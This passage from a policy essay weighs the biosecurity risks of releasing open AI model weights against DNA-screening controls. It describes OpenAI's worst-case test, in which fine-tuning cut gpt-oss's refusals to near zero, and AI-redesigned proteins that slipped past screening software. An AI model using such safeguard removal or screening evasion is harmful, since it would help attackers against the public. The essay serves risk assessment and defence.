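The US government adopted this way of thinking in the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report. NTIA defined marginal risk by comparison with closed models, smaller models and other existing technology.

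NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring. It thought the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions were justified, or to rule out that they ever would be. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter says that no current model, open or closed, helped with biological or other weapons of mass destruction more than information already on the internet did. It warns that this could change with models that are trained on confidential data or are better at multi-step reasoning.

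NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, how long open models take to match an ability that first appears in closed ones. If a closed model turned out to give real help with weapons, this lag could give officials some months to act before an open model could do the same. But NTIA conceded that the evidence might arrive only after models with the dangerous ability existed, and that some of these models might already be open. In that case, monitoring would come too late to prevent their release.

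President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* notes, and his administration has since moved towards promoting openness. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The plan would leave out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays American press accounts, adds that the tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities. Open models might still face a review later if their abilities jumped.

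In November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had long had a policy of "strong support" for open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Officials are more worried about Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that they have discussed making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, but have not restricted the models' use.

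Under the August plan, the government would test closed models, which a company can still withdraw, but not American open models, which it can't. These tests could still give early warning of what open models will be able to do later, though tests of cyberattack abilities would give little warning about biological ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI was deciding in August 2025 whether to publish gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this approach malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods.

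Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it less capable. The researchers then made one version as good as they could at biology and another as good as they could at cyberattacks.

The study compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version did on four tests. The expert scores come from the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

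| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below a group's consensus (80%) |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Above the experts' score (about 20%) |
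| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) |

The model card also puts o3 ahead on the first test, probably because the two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a web browser.

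The cyber version gained much less. The researchers trained it on 264 contest puzzles in which players break into deliberately weak software, but it scored below o3 on the professional-level puzzles. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that extra cyber training did little to fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

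OpenAI used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which for biology means giving a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that mostly scored lower than o3 was probably below it too. The company's safety advisory group agreed. But the margin may not have been large. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

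The other question was whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This question compares the floor without the release, represented by existing open models, to the floor with it, represented by the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not move the frontier much, and they say this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

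Other open models also improved while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment. They were good enough that releasing gpt-oss added less to what people could already do, even though OpenAI had not made the model any safer.

The comparison could overstate or understate what gpt-oss added. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker with a million dollars could already do, and therefore overestimated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could get from gpt-oss, because they used small training sets and fairly simple scaffolding, and did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

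For actors who could afford only one data-centre chip, gpt-oss may have added more to what they could already do than the comparison suggests. It runs on a single such chip, while R1 and Kimi K2 each have more than five times as many weights and could not have run on one at a useful speed.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. It did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to High, though they can rerun many of the comparisons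 between open models.

METR also points out that the study did not cover actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publish the result. That would give everyone access to a more capable model, including people who could never have paid for the retraining.

### When small steps add up

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues object to their own reasoning, warning that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release makes a clear jump.

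Suppose every actor can already reach a score of 60, and a score of 80 is dangerous. Ten developers release models one after another, each scoring two points higher than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after the tenth release every actor can reach 80.

Each step may even be too small to detect. Some of the tests in the gpt-oss study have margins of error several points wide, so a two-point improvement could look like no improvement. If ten successive releases each added two points, every developer could report that its model was "within noise" of the existing ones, even though together the releases had raised the score that anyone can reach by twenty points.

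The problem arises because the baseline rises with every release. Comparing each model with the baseline on a fixed date would help. Against the original baseline of 60, the fifth release would show a rise of ten points and the tenth a rise of twenty.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai in 2026, deals with the problem in two ways. It tells developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. It also sets "red lines", fixed limits for dangers such as biological threats and cyberattacks. If a model crosses one, its developer should suspend the release, however little the model adds to what others have already published. Developers still have to compare their model with existing ones.

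The limits can change because, under the framework, the acceptable level of risk also depends on how well a society can withstand misuse. Better screening of synthetic DNA, for example, might make it safe to release a somewhat more capable model.

A red line would stop the developer of the tenth model in the example only if that developer followed the framework. As *Beyond the Binary* observes, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The floor is the maximum across all released models, so it is set by the least cautious developer whose model is good enough to raise it.

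Once somebody has crossed the line, publishing another model that scores 80 adds nothing to the floor, so a purely marginal test would allow it, but a red line would still forbid it. Withholding that model would not lower the floor, but if developers start to ignore the limit because it has been broken, the next model might score 85. A marginal test alone would never require them to stop at a particular score, as long as each increase is small.

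### Old models and unchanged tasks

An open model can fall further behind the best closed models every year without becoming any less useful to an attacker. People often describe open models by the size of that gap, in months or points, which can therefore be misleading. Modern chess programs are far stronger than IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, but Deep Blue would still beat almost any human.

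A released model's lag behind the newest models matters more if the task gets harder over time. Cybersecurity tasks often do, since defenders can use the newest models to find and fix the flaws that older models can exploit. An attacker with a model two years out of date may find that most of the easily exploited flaws have been fixed. Many biological tasks don't get harder like this. Growing a given virus takes the same steps as it did ten years ago, and a better closed model doesn't make any of them harder. A model that could guide a beginner through those steps in 2026 could still do so in 2036, unless new controls made the materials harder to get.

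The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets absolute red lines, but it also measures models relative to the closed frontier and recommends lighter measures, such as simpler evaluations, for those well below it. Suppose a score of 80 on some biological task is dangerous and the best closed model scores 120. An open model that scored 85 might get only a simple evaluation because it is so far behind, even though it had passed the dangerous level. The red line would work in this case only if the simple evaluation were good enough to show that the model had crossed it.

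Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Tracking the lag between open and closed models, as NTIA wanted to do, would not reveal this. Open models could stay eight months behind closed ones for years and still become capable enough in that time to give a beginner real help.

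## How much could physical controls make up for?

If an AI model whose weights have been released gives beginners real help with biology, nobody will be able to take that help back. Governments could still make dangerous materials harder to get, which might keep attacks as rare as before. How much harder they would need to make it depends on how much the model helps and how many people try to use it.

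### Three factors

A simple formula gives a rough idea. The expected number of successful attacks in a given period is:

expected attacks = N × K × M

N is the number of people who try, K is the chance that each person masters the know-how, and M is the chance that each obtains the materials. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 100 people try over ten years, and each has a 1% chance of mastering the know-how (K) and a 20% chance of getting the materials (M). The formula gives 0.2 expected attacks in ten years, or an average of one every fifty years. If a release then raises K from 1% to 5%, the expected number rises to 1. To bring it back to 0.2, M has to fall from 20% to 4%.

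A release could also increase N, the number of people who try, because the project now looks feasible to them. If N doubles as well, M has to fall to a tenth of its old value.

| Situation | People who try | Know-how | Materials | Expected attacks in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| After the release | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1.0 |
| With stricter controls | 100 | 5% | 4% | 0.2 |
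| Twice as many people try | 200 | 5% | 4% | 0.4 |
| With even stricter controls | 200 | 5% | 2% | 0.2 |

It is uncertain whether current models raise K this much, since the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no detectable effect on its main measure. But later releases could raise it again. If K went from 5% to 25%, M would once more have to fall to a fifth of its value to compensate. K can't go above 100%, though, so with 100 people trying, controls that held M at 0.2% would keep the total at or below 0.2 however good the models became.

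### When one factor affects another

The formula assumes that people who master the know-how are no more likely than anyone else to get the materials. But a model that teaches its users biology might also help them get past the controls on materials, which would make the assumption false.

Suppose the government has brought M down to 4% on average, but the five people in a hundred who master the know-how have a 12% chance of getting the materials. The expected number of attacks is then 100 × 5% × 12% = 0.6, three times the government's target. An official who looked only at the 4% average would think the controls were working. Tests of the controls should therefore use skilled people with the best available models.

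The factors can also interact in ways that help defenders. People learn laboratory work by repeating it, and someone who has to get past a check to replace used-up materials will get less practice, so strict controls may lower K as well as M. Fewer people may try if they expect to be caught.

### What American rules cover

Dean Ball's list of physical controls included mandatory synthesis screening, which governments have worked on more than most of the others. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how it works at companies like his, which make synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds something worrying, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

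American policy on nucleic acid screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that the National Institutes of Health kept following the 2024 framework while other organisations stopped.

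The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the policy's requirements.

| Who or what | Rule under the new policy |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life-science funding who buy DNA or RNA | They must use certified suppliers, which screen every order of 50 or more bases and verify their customers |
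| Recipients who buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals | Screening remains voluntary |
| Benchtop machines already in use | Manufacturers are free to offer trade-ins or buy-backs, but don't have to |

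The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on coverage in Science, reports three American specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening but is unsure whether NIST will get the money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but worries about orders too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering any synthetic DNA.

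Gronvall's point limits how far screening can lower M, the chance of getting the materials. Suppose synthetic DNA accounts for 15 percentage points of the original 20%, and other routes account for 5. Even perfect screening would leave M at 5%, slightly above the 4% needed to make up for the release.

Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone who sells DNA in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill on 29 January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers. In June an open letter, reposted by HEAL Security, called on legislators to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Nobel laureate and protein designer David Baker, and NTI president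 Christine Wormuth.

In mid-November the Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were both still pending. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Both bills lapse if they haven't passed by then, so someone would have to introduce the merged version as a new bill.

Gammack wants a law partly because a company that skips screening can take business from one that screens properly. The November policy eases this problem for suppliers that want federally funded customers. A supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

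### How much coverage is enough?

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sets two targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen their orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

As a rough estimate, suppose an attacker chooses a supplier at random and orders once. If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, the attacker fails 72% of the time. M therefore falls to 28% of its value without screening, still above the 20% that the example requires. If the attacker can try another supplier after a refusal, the chance of success within two attempts rises to about 48%.

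The benefit of screening therefore depends heavily on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. If the supplier reports the order and the police investigate, there may be no second attempt, and the fear of being caught may stop some people from trying at all. In the example, if that fear put off three in ten would-be attackers, the expected number of attacks would fall to about a fifth of what it would be without screening (0.28 × 0.7). Many suppliers already screen, so the improvement on today would be smaller.

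IFP built a more detailed simulation with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It follows an attacker who may be deterred, caught or refused, and may then try again. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefits grew quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. The strategy compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected.

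The comparison works only if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP therefore advises against publishing a list of those that do. That advice is hard to follow under the November policy, because researchers with federal grants have to know which suppliers have certificates. A law covering every supplier would avoid the problem within the United States.

An American screening requirement would not reach suppliers abroad. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, about 25% of them in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. American buyers may have some influence over foreign suppliers. One German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American market rules could spread screening abroad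 in this way without a treaty. The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand are also working on their own screening requirements.

### Sequences the software doesn't recognise

Screening software can also miss a dangerous order. Most of it looks for sequences that resemble those of known threats, but a protein can sometimes do the same job with a quite different sequence. In October 2025 Science published a study by researchers from Microsoft, IBBIS (a non-profit that works on biosecurity standards) and other organisations. They used freely available AI tools to redesign known proteins of concern, then checked whether suppliers' software flagged the new versions.

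The software missed some of the redesigned proteins. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that these were computer tests and that the researchers did not show the proteins would be dangerous. The researchers worked with four DNA suppliers to close the gaps, and screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. The updated software caught many more of the proteins, but not all.

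Nobody could have withdrawn the AI tools, but the companies could update the screening software. Such updates protect only the suppliers that install them, and somebody has to keep paying for new ones. New updates may also become harder to write. In 2024 Baker and the geneticist George Church warned that proteins designed from scratch may bear little resemblance to any natural protein, which would leave the software with little to compare them to.

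One answer is to screen DNA sequences for what they do. A stricter federal standard along these lines was due to take effect on 13 October 2026, but on 2 October Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. IFP considers AI-designed sequences a problem for later, because attackers don't need AI to fool screening software while they can still order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

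### Could restrictions make things worse?

Rob Carlson, who has long studied the economics of biotechnology, argues that restricting DNA synthesis would make people less safe. He made this argument in *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, prepared for a National Academies workshop in April 2024. He thinks that when many people want a product and many can make it, restrictions encourage piracy and push buyers towards sources that nobody monitors. He thinks even the voluntary guidelines of 2010 created such perverse incentives.

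A restriction might lower M at first and raise it later, as an unmonitored supply develops. Carlson says no data suggest that regulating such technologies improves security, and he wants regulators to explain why this time would be different. He rejects the idea that governments must act even when every available measure is more likely to do harm than good, though he is not arguing for doing nothing.

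The crux is whether DNA synthesis is so widely distributed. IFP thinks it isn't yet, because making long, accurate DNA takes advanced chemistry and quality control that people can't reproduce at home. If that's right, buyers refused by the established companies have few other places to go. But benchtop machines could change this by letting more laboratories make their own DNA, which would strengthen Carlson's objection. The Arms Control Association reports that newer machines can make stretches of up to 120 bases, up from about 50, and expects the figure to keep rising.

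The objection is also weaker for checks that are cheap and barely noticeable, since customers have less reason to avoid them. A study cited by IFP found that AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for checks by a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

Gammack also worries about perverse incentives, but he blames the voluntary system, which rewards companies for skipping the checks. Both problems could exist at once. A law that covered every supplier and kept the checks cheap would reduce the incentive to skip them without adding much to the other problem, though it could not stop people from building their own machines.

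### Defence takes longer than attack

Dario Amodei argues that a biological attack may be quick while defence takes years. A vaccine has to reach people one at a time, unlike a software fix, which a company can send to all its customers at once. Even in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP.

Vaccines and protective equipment reduce the number of people an attack would kill, an effect the three-factor formula leaves out. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, partly because they also help against natural pandemics. IFP regards them as the long-term solution and screening as a stopgap until they are ready.

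Screening rules also take time. About 29 months separate Trump's order in May 2025 from full enforcement in October 2027, and the rules cover only federally funded research. In the example, the release raises the expected number of attacks from 0.02 to 0.1 a year. If stricter controls took three years to bring the rate back down, the expected number of attacks in that time would be 0.3, compared with 0.2 in a whole decade without the release. A government that tightened the controls before the release would avoid this.

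In his forum post estimating 100,000 deaths a year from open release, Ryan Greenblatt assumed that no such defences were in place. He put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million, so each 0.1 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a similar pandemic adds 30,000 expected deaths a year. He guessed that models able to help amateurs significantly would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. To reach 100,000 deaths a year from pandemics of this size alone, the increase would have to be about a third of a percentage point.

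One reason to doubt the estimate is that there are few potential bioterrorists, since terrorists rarely seem to choose the method that would kill the most people. Greenblatt accepts that this lowers the risk substantially. But he thinks a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low, and that a widely reported early attack could inspire imitators.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, his estimate comes to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year. Screening would cost far less. IFP cites an analysis which found that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, for a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year.

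If controls cut every attacker's chance of getting the materials by 80%, Greenblatt's figure would fall to about 20,000 deaths a year. If imitators then doubled the number of people who try, the figure would rise to about 40,000.

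## Which of the three does the one-way-bet argument need?

The one-way-bet argument assumes that nobody can undo a release of weights, that governments and companies can change physical controls later, and that, if those controls prove too weak, withholding the weights would have prevented serious harm.

"Undo a release" could refer to the facts a model discloses, the tool its holders keep, or the capability floor. The one-way-bet argument works only if the same one of these is permanent, makes physical controls less effective, and would have been prevented by withholding this particular release. It is easy to combine the permanence of one with the danger of another by mistake. Published facts can't be unpublished, and a model that patiently tutors its user may be dangerous, but these two points together don't support the argument if the facts were already public.

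### Facts that are already public

Facts are permanent, because people who have learned something can't be made to forget it. But if a fact was already in a journal, the release didn't make it permanent.

Materials-first policy already assumes that attackers can get such facts. Dean Ball's 2024 essay proposed controls on machines and DNA orders because instructions alone are not enough to make a weapon. (His views on open models may have changed since. He now works for OpenAI, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports his warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".) In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan likewise accept that AI may lower some information barriers. They want defences at the later steps, such as better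 screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who test the controls by trying to get past them.

A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the customer whether the sequence came from a model or a journal, so public facts in a model make the controls no harder to enforce. The one-way-bet argument therefore fails if "undo" refers to public facts, since withholding the model would still leave them available in the journal.

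Unpublished facts would change this. If a developer had trained a model on a laboratory's private records of a newly identified virus, releasing the weights could permanently disclose those records. Suppliers' software mostly checks for known threats, so it might not flag an order for the new sequence. Withholding the weights would have kept the information secret, since nobody else had it.

But the same reasoning applies to a scientific paper or a stolen laptop. The developer could also take a much less drastic step than withholding the model and leave the laboratory's records out of the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that this works best when the holder can't look the facts up elsewhere.

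Models can also help produce facts that nobody knew. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs killed *E. coli*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses don't infect humans. The researchers had to generate candidates and test them in a laboratory, because the genomes weren't stored in the weights. Someone who downloads such a model can generate more, so any danger comes from the tool.

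### Difficulty, not secrecy

After the release of Kimi K3, V. Anantha Nageswaran, the chief economic adviser to the Indian government, gave his personal views in an essay for Mint, an Indian business newspaper. His argument rests on the tool. He opposes a general ban on powerful open models because attackers already have copies, because nearly all users are honest and many of them find flaws and build protections, and because a ban would return power to a few large companies. For most harms he prefers better security and faster fixes. He makes an exception for biology because defenders can block a computer virus and patch against it, but can't do the same with a pathogen that is spreading.

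He writes that most of the knowledge behind a pathogen is already in books and papers. In his view the protection was difficulty, "never secrecy", because a weapon demands training, tacit skill, trial and error, time and coordination. He thinks AI removes this difficulty, because a capable model can condense expertise, help with a step that keeps failing, and stand in for a mentor. If he is right, a developer can't show that a release is safe by showing that the model contains nothing new.

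In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI models made no detectable difference to the main result. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. This suggests that missing tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back, so "dissolves" was too strong a word for the models of mid-2025. But people can correct some of a downloaded model's bad advice, for example by connecting it to software that checks its answers.

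### From one judgment to a standing requirement

Whenever somebody finds a better way to use a released model, officials have to check again whether physical controls can cope with what its users can do. For a published book, they can check once whether the controls can cope with what readers learn from it, because the text will not change.

Suppose that on release day 1% of the people who try would master the know-how, and officials are satisfied with controls that give each person a 20% chance of getting the materials. If better methods then double the share who master the know-how every two years, officials have to halve the chance of getting the materials just as often to keep the risk the same. After six years they would have to hold it to 2.5%, even if nobody had published another model. Progress would be less regular in practice. The controls would not have to tighten forever, because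 the share who master the know-how can't go above 100%, but they would have to stay in place for as long as people kept the file.

For the same reason, Premise 2 is less reassuring than it sounds. Governments that can tighten a control can also relax it, neglect it or run out of money for it. The United States, for example, was fifteen months late in replacing its DNA screening framework. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this kind of defence, admit that the US government's record on it is "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures.

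The standing requirement is also a problem for the argument's conclusion that developers should wait until someone has shown that the controls suffice. Nobody can show that today's controls will cope with every future use of a model. Under that standard, developers could never publish any model, even one far too weak to help an attacker. A workable standard would require developers to show that the controls can cope with the model as tested, plus a reasonable allowance for improvement.

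So the tool is permanent and strains the controls. Whether withholding it would help depends on whether attackers can download an equally good one from another developer.

### Is permanence a harm in itself?

Some people reply, correctly, that permanence by itself harms nobody. For example, it doesn't matter that nobody can withdraw a harmless spelling checker. Permanence is a problem only when a model might turn out to be dangerous, because it takes away the chance to respond.

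In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer could find out after a year whether it is. A harmless model brings 10 points of benefit for each year it is available, while a dangerous one does 50 points of net damage. The table covers ten years.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 100 | −50 | 85 |
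| Release permanently now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release permanently | 90 | −450 | 36 |

Permanent release is still better than never releasing, which scores 0. But waiting is worth about twice as much as releasing permanently now if the developer learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing, it gives up a year of benefits and gains too little in return. The example supports testing the model or offering it as a hosted service first, but not holding it back indefinitely without trying to find out more.

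Supporters of open weights can also point out that the benefits are permanent. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A user who has downloaded a model doesn't depend on its developer staying in business or keeping the same terms.

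The table already includes these benefits for all ten years. They make release more attractive, but a developer that waits gives up only the first year of them if the model proves harmless. Sometimes that year can't be made up, for example if patients die before researchers find a treatment the model would have helped them find sooner. Waiting then causes a permanent loss too, and the choice depends on which loss is larger.

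Even withdrawing a closed model can have lasting effects. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argues that the American order against those models did damage that "cannot be undone", because customers, especially in Europe, learned that relying on American models for anything essential might be unwise.

People can sometimes get the benefits of open weights without a permanent release. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt values open weights largely because they let outside researchers study AI safety. He says this benefit would be substantially smaller if companies gave those researchers better access to their closed models.

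Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to weigh benefits, misuse and permanence under four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The model scores each policy by taking its yearly benefits and subtracting its yearly harm and a one-time amount for losses caused by being unable to recall the weights. Ordinary misuse counts only as yearly harm, so it is not subtracted twice.

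Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, all of which counted permanence against open weights. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access came out best in only 2.5% of the quarter of cases with the least misuse by casual attackers, but in 38.2% of the quarter with the most. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the assumptions to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from data. With wider ranges for the assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases. The results still show that someone can count permanence as a real drawback and favour release.

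### Can the controls follow the release?

Premise 2 can also count against the conclusion. If governments can tighten physical controls at any time, a developer could publish now, and governments could respond if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The weights would stay public, but stricter controls might offset most of the added danger.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They therefore urge societies to reduce the harm they should expect from an ability that has already spread. Once developers decide that a published model is unacceptably risky, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for "ecosystem-level responses", meaning defences outside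 the model, and offers little else.

This reply assumes that the controls can become strict enough. Greenblatt thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later models that substantially help with research into new biological weapons.

The controls also have to arrive in time, and Dario Amodei's point that defence may take years counts against this reply. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and so has an interest in the outcome, but the slow progress of American screening rules supports his point. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he also worries that attackers may need only widely available materials. If that is true, controls on materials would not help much whether or not the weights were public.

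In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests building defences before the weights are released. She calls the lag between leading closed models and freely available ones an "adaptation buffer", because governments can use it to see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, though she says she is not an expert in the field. She favours modest delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, but thinks trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

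Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here defenders need a random time averaging 1/μ years, attackers need a random time averaging 1/λ years to get an equally good model some other way, and the developer publishes its weights after τ years. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish before attackers do if the developer never publishes. The second part accounts for the deadline that publication sets.

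Commey is mainly concerned with cybersecurity, but the formula can illustrate the problem in biology. Suppose defences take 29 months on average, the time between President Trump's order on DNA screening and the date its replacement takes full effect. Suppose also that attackers would wait eight months on average for another developer to publish a similar model.

| Average time to build defences | Developer waits one year | Developer never publishes |
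|---|---|---|
| 29 months | 18% | 22% |
| 6 months | 55% | 57% |

With a rival so close behind, building defences faster helps far more than holding the weights back longer. Adjustable controls are a good reason to publish once the defences are nearly ready, but a much weaker reason to publish before then, because governments would have to move faster than they have so far.

### When everyone has the tool

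The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA shows how the floor differs from the tool. Meta first gave approved researchers copies that it could not remotely delete, so they held the tool permanently. A week later, the leak made the same file available to anyone who wanted it. Until then, Meta had a list of everyone it had given the weights to, and could have questioned them if someone had misused the model.

If only a few known people hold a dangerous tool, police can watch them and DNA suppliers can look out for their names. Once anyone can get it, the controls have to work for every customer of every supplier, including suppliers in countries with no screening law. Overestimating those controls then exposes everyone to the danger.

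A release also helps some actors more than others. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. The chance that an actor still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so this is also the share of the model's usefulness that release adds for that actor at that point. With his illustrative figures, the share after one year is:

- about 39% for sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency that can steal weights or copy a hosted model;
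- about 50% for ordinary defenders;
- nearly 100% for casual attackers, who have no other route.

A government with a weapons programme can make its own DNA, so screening is mainly useful against people with few resources. A release gives those people the most new help. The floor therefore puts more strain on physical controls than a leak to a single well-equipped group would.

### One developer or all of them?

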